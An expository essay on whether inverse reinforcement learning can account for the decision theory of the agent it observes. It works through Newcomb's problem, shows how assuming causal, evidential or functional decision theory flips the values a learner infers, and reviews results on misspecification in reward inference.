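# Can inverse reinforcement learning account for the decision theory of the agent it observes?

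## Inferring values from behaviour, and three theories of rational choice

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what an agent values from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical score for how good each situation is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In IRL, the observer starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early algorithms for it. Economists had been doing much the same thing since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice", estimating what workers or car buyers want from the choices they make. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys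 the two fields as traditions working on the same problem.

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and values ought to choose. It matters to IRL because nobody can infer values from choices without some view of how values lead to choices. Philosophers have proposed several such views, which sometimes predict different choices for a person who wants money. An observer who assumes the wrong one may infer the wrong values. The obvious fix is to have the observer learn the agent's decision theory as well, but whether this can work is an open question. Stating that question precisely requires concepts from both fields.

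### From actions to a reward function

IRL usually assumes a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent acting in a world. The model has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the agent ends up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

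Driving is a good example, and it is also the largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. A state is a place on the road network, an action is a turn, and the transitions are nearly trivial, since turning left puts you on the street to the left. The observer does not know how drivers weigh travel time against hills, safety or scenery. Barnes and colleagues fitted such preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The problem is "inverse" because the data include the drivers' turns but not their preferences, as Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

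Even when the agent is perfectly rational, its behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a little world of four states in which the agent keeps steering back to one of them, s1. From s1 its preferred action leads to s1 again with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. Perhaps the agent likes s1. Or perhaps it likes s2, or s3, and s1 is merely the way there. Their answer is to give up on finding a single reward function and to keep a probability for every candidate, using Bayes' rule:

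P(R | O) ∝ P(O | R) × P(R)

O is the record of behaviour, a list of states and the actions the agent took in them. P(R), the prior, is how plausible the observer finds reward function R before seeing O. P(O | R), the likelihood, is how probable O would be if R were what the agent values. P(R | O), the posterior, is how plausible the observer should find R after seeing O. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer still has to scale the products to add up to 1.

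The likelihood does most of the work. The usual choice for a single action is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over every action b open to the agent in state s, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on:

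Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

with V(s′) standing for the highest Q available in state s′, and the sum running over the states that might come next. The remaining symbol, β, is a number for how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses blindly, and as β grows it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q. (Ramachandran and Amir write α for this number, and economists tend to keep β for the discount factor.) For a whole record of behaviour the observer multiplies the probabilities of the single choices.

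This rule, the "softmax", is an assumption the observer makes about how the agent chooses, not something inferred from the data. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that their expert is trying to maximise total reward and that his policy does not change over time. They adopt the exponential form because it fits those assumptions and "is easy to reason with". Russell also assumed a reward-maximising agent when he first stated the problem, which was to find the reward function that an agent "is optimizing".

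Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two simulated agents that did not follow the formula, in random worlds of 10 to 1,000 states. One agent's training was cut short, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is somewhat reassuring, but both agents were pursuing reward in the ordinary way and falling a little short.

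Kang shows something odder, which is that two quite different agents can stand behind the softmax. The first never makes a mistake. It has private reasons that vary from moment to moment, random amounts that it adds to the value of each option and that the observer cannot see, and it always takes the best option on balance. The second has no hidden reasons and randomises on purpose, because it gets a bonus for being unpredictable. With suitable scaling the two produce identical choice probabilities, and no quantity of data on states and actions can separate them. (Over many steps their Q also takes the noise in future choices into account, but for a single choice the formula is the one above.)

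For example, suppose an agent walks into a room, sees 1,000 dollars on a table, and takes the money rather than leaving with nothing. The observer starts with two hypotheses that it considers equally likely. Either the agent likes money and values the 1,000 dollars at 1, or it dislikes money and values them at −1. Leaving with nothing is worth 0 in both cases. There is no future to consider, so Q is the value of the outcome. With β set at 2, an agent that likes money takes it with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and an agent that dislikes money takes it with probability 0.12. Since the priors were equal, the observer is now 88 per cent confident that the agent likes money. Two more visits with the same result raise that to about 99.8 per cent.

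Those percentages depend on β as much as on the cash. At β = 0, both candidates predict a 50% chance of each choice, so the observer would learn nothing even from a thousand visits. An observer convinced that this agent always chooses the option it likes less would take the same three visits as evidence that it dislikes money.

Q itself contains a further assumption. It is an average over what may follow an action, with weights given by T. Nobody would dispute what the weights should be when cash is lying on a table, but philosophers do dispute them in one famous case.

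### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the case in 1960, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in the box.

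The predictor has accuracy q, meaning that whichever option the agent takes, the forecast was right with probability q. The agent knows all of this and, by stipulation, cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

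Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column. But if the predictor is good, nearly everyone who leaves with a million dollars is a one-boxer. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that the argument over who is right has gone on for more than fifty years without agreement.

The case is odd because the agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) define a problem as Newcomb-like whenever an action is evidence about the state of the world beyond what the action causes.

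### Three ways to rank the options

The three theories considered here all rank an action by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs the action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) follows the philosopher James Joyce in holding that the theories differ only in how they treat that supposition. They disagree about what an agent may change, and what it must hold fixed, when it imagines taking one box.

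Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by the outcomes the agent should expect on learning that it had taken them. Writing U for utility, A for the action and E for an expected value,

EDT's value for a = E[U | A = a]

The vertical bar is ordinary conditional probability. News that one had taken only the opaque box would be strong evidence that the predictor had seen it coming, so on that supposition the million is there with probability q. On the news that one had taken both, it is there with probability 1 − q. Hence

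one box: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − q) × 1,001,000 + q × 1,000

At q = 0.99 these come to 990,000 and 11,000, so the verdict is to take one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 999,000 for the first figure in their discussion of EDT, which must be a slip, as they give 990,000 for the same sum a page or two later.) The two sums are equal at q = 0.5005, so with these payoffs a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss would be enough for the same verdict.

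The formula gives no value to an action that the agent is certain it will not take, because one cannot condition on an event of probability zero. An agent already certain that it will two-box therefore two-boxes. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey devised refinements of EDT that also lead to two-boxing. However, an agent that follows the plain formula and is initially uncertain what it will do one-boxes.

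Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the outcomes they would cause:

CDT's value for a = E[U | do(A = a)]

The "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. The agent takes its model of the world, sets the action to a by hand, and lets only the effects of the action change. Everything else stays as it was, including the forecast and the contents of the box. So let p be the agent's probability, whatever that is, that the opaque box is full:

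one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more for every p, so q no longer affects the choice. At q = 0.99, a CDT agent that knows itself well will expect the predictor to have foreseen its two-boxing, which makes p equal to 0.01 and the two sums 10,000 and 11,000. If it somehow thought the predictor had mistaken it for a one-boxer, with p at 0.99, it would compare 990,000 with 991,000 and still take both.

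CDT does not depend on Pearl's notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several older versions. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, building on Robert Stalnaker, use the probability of a conditional such as "if I took one box, the million would be there". David Lewis has the agent average over hypotheses about how what it cares about depends causally on its acts. Newcomb's problem has in effect two such hypotheses, "full whatever I do" and "empty whatever I do", and under each of them taking both boxes gains an extra thousand. All of these versions yield two-boxing.

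Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares put forward as an improvement on both, ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision function, counting every place where something computes or predicts that function. Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither has any effect on the other. But anyone who wonders what would follow if the sum came out differently has to imagine a different number on both displays. A good predictor, they argue, has something like the second calculator, namely an accurate model of how the agent decides. The agent should then ask what would happen if its decision function gave a different answer, and let the forecast change along with the act:

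FDT's value for a = E[U | do(F = a)]

where F is the output of the agent's decision function in the situation at hand. If F is "one box", the agent takes one box and the million is there with probability 0.99. If F is "both boxes", that probability is 0.01. The values are 990,000 and 11,000, and an FDT agent takes one box.

These sums are the same as under EDT, but FDT reaches them differently. EDT keeps every correlation between the act and the rest of the world, while FDT keeps only those that run through causes or through the decision function. The two theories can therefore disagree, for example when a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT slightly differently, as an intervention on the agent's decision rule, whereas CDT intervenes on the single act.

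FDT is also the least finished of the three. To apply CDT, an agent needs a graph of what causes what, and Pearl has worked out how to get one from observation and experiment. FDT needs a graph of what depends logically on what, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet knows how to construct one in general. The description of Newcomb's problem includes the graph, but an observer who wanted to model an ordinary agent as a follower of FDT would have to find another way to get it.

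The choice among the three theories matters only in Newcomb-like problems. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when everything correlated with an action is an effect of that action, the three formulas give the same number. Taking 1,000 dollars off a table is such a case, so the example of the room didn't need a decision theory.

Defenders of two-boxing hold that the game rewards irrational people. Schwarz compares it to air travel, where passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. A causal decision theorist can even agree that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, while maintaining that the act itself is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it reaches its decision, so the million is open to anyone who predictably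 takes one box. To infer an agent's values, an observer needs to know which decision rule the agent actually uses, not which theory is correct, and the agent's rule may well be a bad one.

### Decision theory and decision procedure

Agents also make mistakes. A convinced causal decision theorist might leave the thousand behind out of haste or confusion, and someone with no theory might take both boxes from habit. An agent's decision procedure, or planner, is everything in it that turns its values into actions, including its biases and computational limits. Its decision theory is the part of that procedure that specifies how to rank actions given beliefs and values. A tendency to underestimate how long a job will take belongs to the wider procedure, and a person can have it under any of the three theories. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences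 of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the joint product of a planning algorithm and a reward function, and ask whether anyone can separate the two.

The learner's behavioural model is its assumption about how the agent chooses. In the softmax formula, β is a single number that roughly accounts for all the agent's lapses, whether from haste, confusion or habit. The decision theory determines how Q weights the possible outcomes of an action.

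A forum post, *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, describes an IRL observer watching agents face Newcomb's problem. One agent takes both boxes. Another takes only the opaque box and leaves 1,000 dollars in plain view. Suppose the observer knows the rules, the payoffs and the predictor's record of 99 per cent, but not what either agent wants or how either decides. In the room with the table, picking up the money was good evidence of liking money. What does the observer learn about the values of someone who takes one box?

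## How the wrong decision theory produces the wrong values

In *Problems integrating decision theory and inverse reinforcement learning*, posted on LessWrong on 8 May 2018, agilecaveman argues that a learner would get a one-boxer's values backwards. Both agents in the example like money, but the one-boxer follows FDT and the two-boxer follows CDT. The learner looks for reward functions that rank the action each agent took above the actions it passed up. It gets the CDT agent's values right, but when the FDT agent leaves a thousand dollars behind, it infers that this agent values a lack of money. Agilecaveman concludes that a naive learner in effect assumes CDT and will misjudge agents with a more sophisticated decision theory, including humans.

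The post is short and contains no algebra. But the case is simple enough to work through, and some of the conclusions depend on details the post mentions only briefly.

### The sign of w

Suppose the learner considers only reward functions of the form

U = w × dollars

where w is positive for an agent that likes money, negative for one that dislikes it and zero for one that doesn't care. The learner knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy q, and it assumes that the agent takes whichever option the agent's decision theory ranks highest. If the learner assumes CDT, the chance p that the opaque box is full is the same for both options, so the million cancels:

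both boxes − one box = w × 1,000

Taking one box can be the best option only if this difference is zero or less. So the learner infers that w ≤ 0. If it assumes EDT or FDT instead, the difference comes from the sums that contain q:

one box − both boxes = w × (2,000,000 × q − 1,001,000)

When q is above 0.5005, the bracket is positive and the learner infers that w ≥ 0. The two readings of the same act are compatible only if w = 0.

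The reverse error occurs when a CDT agent takes both boxes and the observer assumes it follows FDT. Taking both boxes implies w ≥ 0 under CDT, which is correct for the CDT agent in the example, but w ≤ 0 under FDT. This is because an FDT agent that liked money would have left the thousand.

| | Learner assumes CDT | Learner assumes EDT or FDT (q above 0.5005) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | w ≤ 0 | w ≥ 0 |
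| Agent takes both boxes | w ≥ 0 | w ≤ 0 |

This rules out the simplest version of the fix, assuming that everyone uses FDT. As agilecaveman points out, that assumption gives the wrong answer for anyone who doesn't.

The two mistakes also differ greatly in size. Suppose the softmax learner in the room with the table has β at 2 and starts with even odds on whether the agent values 1,000 dollars at 1 or at −1. If it assumes CDT and sees one-boxing, it thinks the agent has given up 1,000 dollars and becomes 88 per cent confident that the agent dislikes money. Seeing the same agent take the cash in the room once would restore even odds. If it instead assumes FDT, with q at 0.99, and sees two-boxing, it calculates that the agent has given up 979,000 dollars. The odds that the agent dislikes money become about 10^850 to 1, and the agent would have to take the thousand dollars from the table 979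 times to restore even odds. A learner that estimates β along with w can avoid this conclusion by attributing the act to carelessness, but then it learns almost nothing about the agent's values from any of these choices.

### A third option, and values attached to acts

The list of available actions matters too, as agilecaveman noticed. Let the agent also be free to walk away with nothing. A learner that assumes CDT now has a second comparison to make when it sees one-boxing:

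one box − nothing = w × p × 1,000,000

The agent preferred one box to nothing, so w ≥ 0, provided it gave the opaque box any chance of being full. It also preferred one box to both, so w ≤ 0. Together these imply that w = 0. The learner no longer thinks that the agent dislikes money, but it has also ruled out the truth, which is that the agent likes money. An agent with w = 0 would have been indifferent among the three options. The same thing happens to a learner that assumes FDT and watches a two-boxer.

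The softmax learner does much better here, somewhat by accident. Suppose it assumes CDT and takes p to be 0.01. If the agent likes money, one-boxing was a mistake that cost it 1,000 dollars. If the agent dislikes money, it should have walked away, and taking the opaque box was a mistake ten times as large. Softmax makes smaller mistakes more likely, so the learner's odds that the agent likes money are roughly 58 million to 1. Adding the option to walk away takes the learner from 88 per cent confidence in the wrong sign to near certainty in the right one, although its theory of the agent is as wrong as before. It still gets the strength wrong. If w could take any value, the learner would infer that the agent values 1,000 dollars at only about 0.1.

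Much of the information about an agent's values comes from the options it turned down, and the learner has to guess what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the learner guesses wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught her eye, and she never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that thinks she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, paying more, and getting fewer peanuts.

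Freedman and colleagues then simulated people who chose routes across small grids with patches of lava, and gave the learner a different set of possible routes from the one the simulated person had. The mismatch often made no difference, and the median loss was zero for every kind they tried. The worst losses came when the learner's set included the best route but the person's did not, and each set also had routes that the other lacked. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she took a long one that ran into lava. The learner treated this as a rejection of a route that avoided lava altogether, and inferred badly wrong values. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem who has come to play a game for money may well not have considered walking away with nothing.

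All of this assumed that the agent cares only about dollars. Suppose the learner also allows the agent to care about its own actions, and let v be the dollar value it attaches to leaving the thousand behind, perhaps because it dislikes looking greedy. Under CDT, one-boxing is then the best option for an agent that likes money if v is at least 1,000. Adding the option of walking away doesn't refute this, because an agent that walks away also gets v for leaving the thousand behind, but has no chance of a million.

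I would be wrong to treat such explanations as equally believable.

A learner that assumes FDT can likewise still conclude that the two-boxer loves money, but at q = 0.99 it has to suppose that the agent would pay 979,000 dollars for the pleasure of taking both boxes. Inferring a distaste for greed worth 1,000 dollars is the more dangerous error because it is much more believable. A learner that makes this error gives a plausible account of a person who likes money but has a scruple about it, when the person has no such scruple. The learner would need to see further choices, for example with different sums in the boxes, to tell whether the scruple is real.

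### Two ways to write down the problem

Whether naive IRL assumes CDT may depend on how the modeller represents Newcomb's problem, because an IRL algorithm has no setting for decision theory. It has states, actions and transition probabilities, and there are at least two natural ways to translate the problem into those terms.

One way to model Newcomb's problem is to make the contents of the opaque box part of the state. The agent starts in "full" or "empty" and can't move between them. In either state, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Since the agent can't see which state it is in, it averages over the two, using the same probability p for both actions. This is CDT's calculation, so IRL infers w ≤ 0 for a one-boxer, as agilecaveman expected.

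The other way is to have a single starting state, "facing the boxes", and to fill in the transition probabilities from the records of earlier players:

T(boxes, one box, $1,000,000) = q

T(boxes, one box, $0) = 1 − q

T(boxes, both boxes, $1,000) = q

T(boxes, both boxes, $1,001,000) = 1 − q

Here the model in effect draws the contents of the box after the agent acts, at the observed frequencies. Apart from the discount factor, the difference in Q between taking one box and taking both is now w × (2,000,000 × q − 1,001,000), as in EDT's calculation. The same algorithm now infers that the one-boxer has w ≥ 0 and the two-boxer has w ≤ 0.

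The algebra of IRL explains why the encoding has so much influence. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that Ng and Russell place on a reward function. The reward for the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

Σ T(s, a₁, s′) × V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

for the chosen action a₁ and every alternative a. Whoever fills in T has therefore settled how the agent weighs its prospects, perhaps without noticing that there was anything to settle.

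The encoding an engineer chooses depends on where T comes from. MacDermott and colleagues point out that EDT needs only associations, which one can estimate by recording what similar agents saw, did and got when they faced the same decision. An engineer who estimates T from logs of past behaviour does this, and so builds a learner that reasons like EDT. If the engineer instead runs an experiment in which a coin, tossed after the forecast, decides how many boxes each player takes, the forecast can't track the coin. The million then turns up equally often whether players take one box or two, and the learner reasons like CDT. agilecaveman allows that the result "depends a little bit" on the states that the learner works with, though in this example it depends on them entirely.

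An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed transition function T, whatever policy the agent follows, but Newcomb's predictor may respond to the policy itself. Suppose an agent one-boxes at random 70 per cent of the time, and the predictor knows this percentage but not what the agent will choose today, so it forecasts one-boxing with probability 0.7. The million is then in the box 70 per cent of the time whichever option the agent takes, and the agent's own record shows two-boxing paying 1,000 dollars more on average. Records pooled from committed one-boxers and committed two-boxers would show one-boxing paying far more. An observer could therefore arrive at CDT's expected payoffs by studying one such randomizing agent for a long time, or at EDT's by studying many committed agents of both kinds.

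Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied agents that learn from rewards in such settings, where payoffs or transitions depend on the agent's policy. A policy is ratifiable if its actions are still the best ones given that the agent follows it. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable here, because an agent known to one-box could gain an extra thousand by taking both boxes. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), they found that agents learning the values of actions can converge only to ratifiable policies, and may miss the optimal one. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes a simpler experiment, in which basic learning algorithms trained on a version of Newcomb's problem settled on the action with the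 highest expected utility. It suggests trying techniques from causal decision theory as an alternative. So even if we can inspect an agent's code, knowing that it learned from rewards doesn't tell us which decision theory its behaviour will fit.

### The other proposed fixes

Modelling the agent's decision theory is one of six possible solutions that agilecaveman considers. The post describes this as hard because the learner would first have to find out what the agent's decision theory is, and adds that people had not identified it as a hard problem.

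Two of the other proposals try to account for the one-boxer's higher winnings. One is to observe that it makes more money in the long run. agilecaveman replies that the learner is comparing two acts, taking the second box or leaving it, not two kinds of agent. That reply works against the first encoding but not the second, where T already includes the higher winnings of one-boxers. The other proposal is to have the learner model "the decision to become the type of agent that one-boxes". agilecaveman thinks this amounts to assuming FDT. That isn't quite right in theory, because a CDT agent would also choose to become a one-boxer if it got the chance before the forecast. But most agents never get that chance, and a learner that models them as if they had will infer that every two-boxer turned down a large sum. In practice, it makes the same mistake as a learner that assumes FDT.

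The learner could also use only simple choices, where the theories agree, though agilecaveman doubts that these reveal everything people value. Or it could look at the agent's internal evaluations, which agilecaveman dismisses as circular because they are so closely related to the values it is trying to find. Finally, it could average over many situations, but agilecaveman expects this to work only if Newcomb-like problems don't dominate. Even rare ones can dominate, because a softmax learner gives more weight to choices with more at stake. In the earlier example, it took 979 of the two-boxer's ordinary choices to offset a single Newcomb-like one.

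The post also raises a concern about agents who know that the learner is watching. Suppose the learner takes one-boxing as a sign of disliking money, and will later hand out resources according to the values it infers. An FDT agent that stands to gain more from the learner than from the boxes will start two-boxing to show that it values money. A CDT agent would also take the learner's later allocation into account, because it is a causal effect of what the agent does now. agilecaveman fears that a powerful learner could make people less cooperative with each other just by misreading cooperation.

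### Are Newcomb-like choices too rare to matter?

One commenter on the post asked how many real decisions are enough like Newcomb's problem for this to matter. If hardly any are, an observer could assume whatever decision theory is convenient and rarely go wrong.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes Arif Ahmed, who calls Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face, even with a predictor that is only 90 per cent accurate. Neal disagrees, because a predictor needs only enough accuracy for EDT and CDT to conflict, and he argues that present-day statistics could achieve this. He concedes that nobody is likely to stage his scenarios, for practical, ethical and financial reasons. One of his conditions for a true Newcomb problem is that nothing the agent knows about itself may change how likely it thinks the prediction is to be right, given its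 choice. This condition is hard to meet in daily life, because people often know their own inclinations, and someone who already knows what a predictor would have picked up on learns little more about the prediction from their own choice.

The blog essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm* takes the opposite view. It argues that people constantly form impressions of how others make decisions and act on them, and that many of the resulting situations don't feel like decision problems. The main example in *Newcomb's Paradox occurs in real life* (2026) is lending. A lender tries to predict whether a borrower will repay and lends only if the forecast is good, so defaulting is like taking both boxes.

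The comparison is instructive but inexact, because a borrower already has the money when she decides whether to repay, so the "box" is transparent. As MacDermott and colleagues note, the agent's decision then gives no evidence about the contents, and EDT no longer favours one-boxing. FDT still can, because it treats the lender's forecast as depending on how the borrower decides. Penalties for default also give a borrower who likes money an ordinary reason to repay. Without them, an observer that assumed either CDT or EDT would have to explain repayment by a dislike of money or a taste for honesty. Everyday cases tend to combine prediction with ordinary incentives in this way, so an observer that assumes the wrong decision theory may still get the values right, provided that it knows about the penalties.

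Some evidence also suggests that it is hard to assign people a decision theory from their choices in Newcomb's problem. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, gave 40 people a version in which a computer program made the prediction from a database of earlier choices, and 26 of them (65 per cent) took one box. Shafir and Tversky suspected "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though their choice could influence an outcome that is already fixed, without really believing that it can. They did not conclude that the people who took one box were evidential decision theorists.

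In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by competing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both compete. In experiments with this game, many people competed when they knew the other player had competed and when they knew the other had cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know what the other had done. A learner that assumed causal decision theory would infer a desire for money from the first two choices and something like its opposite from the third, although only the player's information had changed.

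Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, found that small changes in presentation can reverse which choice most people make. Participants imagined a game show whose host offers them 1,000 dollars. A machine has already put a million in their bank account if it predicted that they would refuse. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the thousand (one-boxing). In the second, 61 of 92 took it. The second version added a sentence explaining that the machine collected its information before the show. It also asked about all four possible outcomes, while the first asked only about the two in which the machine was right. The researchers also recruited people for the second experiment through a different website. They think the extra questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and still found a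 majority of one-boxers.

A learner that assumed CDT and accurate beliefs would conclude, implausibly, that 85 per cent of the first group don't like money, against 34 per cent of the second. More likely, many one-boxers tacitly took the strong correlation for a causal connection, roughly as Greene and colleagues suggest. In that case they may have been following CDT with mistaken beliefs about the game, and the learner would have to get those beliefs right as well as the decision theory. The two-boxers didn't fit CDT perfectly either. When asked to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment said they would prefer to learn that they had taken the thousand. On any of the three theories, someone who wants money should hope to learn that they had refused it, because they would then almost certainly have a million.

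The dollars were imaginary, and the researchers excluded more than two-thirds of their recruits, mostly for failing checks of attention or understanding, so the exact percentages don't mean much. These problems don't explain the instability as easily. It suggests that many people have no settled rule for such cases, and that an observer who inferred one from a single choice would often be mistaking the effect of the question's wording for a rule.

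A second commenter on the post answered the rarity objection more directly, arguing that Newcomb-like problems aren't needed because any bad model of how a person gets from values to actions can lead the learner to the wrong values. The commenter's example was the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a job will take. A student who thinks an essay will take three days, when it will really take six, starts three days before the deadline and hands it in late. A learner that assumes her forecast was accurate must infer that she knew she would be late and started when she did anyway. It might explain this by inferring that she valued her free time more than punctuality. If she spent that free time bored, almost the only explanation left is that she enjoys missing deadlines.

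Knowing the student's decision theory wouldn't help here, because her mistake is in another part of her decision procedure. Cases like her late essay are much more common than Newcomb's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), the first item on the commenter's reading list, addresses the general problem.

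## How far an assumed model of choice may be wrong

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that any model of human choice an observer can write down will be wrong somewhere, except perhaps for very narrow tasks, and they ask which mistakes matter. If small mistakes about how an agent chooses led only to small mistakes about its values, an observer would need just a rough idea of the agent's decision theory.

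### When an inferred reward function is close enough

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the policy of an agent with that reward. The agent really chooses according to some other function, g. If its true reward function is R*, a learner with unlimited data sees the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

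f(R′) = g(R*)

The learner's mistake is harmless if R′ is equivalent to R*, written R′ ≡ R*, in whatever sense the learner's purpose requires. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
2. f ≠ g, so the model is in fact wrong.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
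4. f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies R₁ ≡ R₂, so the learner succeeds although its model is wrong.

Skalse and Abate use two senses of "equivalent". In the weaker sense, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in the given environment. In the stronger sense, they must rank all policies in the same order. The stronger sense matters to anyone who can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others.

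Different reward functions can rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that only three changes to a reward function, alone or in combination, preserve this order. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second raises the reward in some of the states an action can lead to and lowers it in others, keeping the average the same. The third, "potential shaping", gives part of later rewards early and then subtracts it.

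They then work out which errors the usual models tolerate. They consider the softmax, perfect optimality and "maximum causal entropy", in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole order right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Softmax | Any, if the agent tries every action sometimes and takes the optimal ones most often | A wrong β only |
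| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The first row is easy to prove for the weaker standard. A learner that assumes optimality infers a reward function that makes the observed actions, and no others, optimal. If the true reward function has the same optimal actions, the agent was behaving optimally and the learner's model was correct.

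The softmax row is more encouraging, because a softmax learner is robust to almost any pattern of carelessness. Suppose an agent takes the best of four actions 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time, however bad they are. This isn't softmax behaviour, but the learner will still get the best policy right. It can fail when the agent has a consistent bias, like the student who always starts her essay three days before the deadline, because the action she takes most often is not the best one.

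### A wrong model of the world

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for any behavioural model in which the policy stays the same when the reward changes in ways that don't affect the order of policies. (They make an exception for the discount factor in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next.)

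Skalse and Abate note that researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and that it is often hard to find out which one an agent used. Suppose someone would enjoy a concert one and a half times as much as a cake, but values anything a year away at 60 per cent of its worth today. Offered a cake now or a concert next year, she takes the cake, because the concert is worth only 0.9 times as much to her. A learner that assumes she doesn't discount at all will infer that she likes cake at least as much as concerts. It may then give her a cake when both are available tonight, although she would prefer the concert.

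These theorems concern exact equivalence. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even mild errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. It measures these errors with distances tied to the most an agent could lose by pursuing one reward function in place of another. Skalse and Abate had been too optimistic in 2023, when they presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function would still give similar optimal policies and left the matter for later work.

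Suppose the learner's model says that an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting 9 from the reward in B leaves the action's expected reward unchanged under this model, so the learner can't distinguish the original reward function from the altered one by observing behaviour. But if the real probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the change lowers the action's expected reward by 1. Making both changes a million times larger lowers it by a million, and the learner still can't detect the difference.

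This is a worst case, and a learner with a sensible prior would consider such a reward function unlikely. Skalse and Abate suggest that their framework could cover such learners if the true reward function probably belongs to some limited set and the learner searches within that set.

### Newcomb's problem as a wrong transition model

Skalse and Abate do not discuss decision theory, but their framework applies to it quite directly, at least in a one-shot Newcomb problem. CDT and EDT differ only in the probabilities they give to the outcomes of each action:

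| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $1,000,000 after taking one box | p | q |
| Chance of $1,001,000 after taking both | p | 1 − q |

In the notation of IRL, each column is a transition function. A learner that assumes CDT when the agent follows EDT therefore makes the same error as a learner with the wrong transition probabilities. (FDT gives the same numbers as EDT here.)

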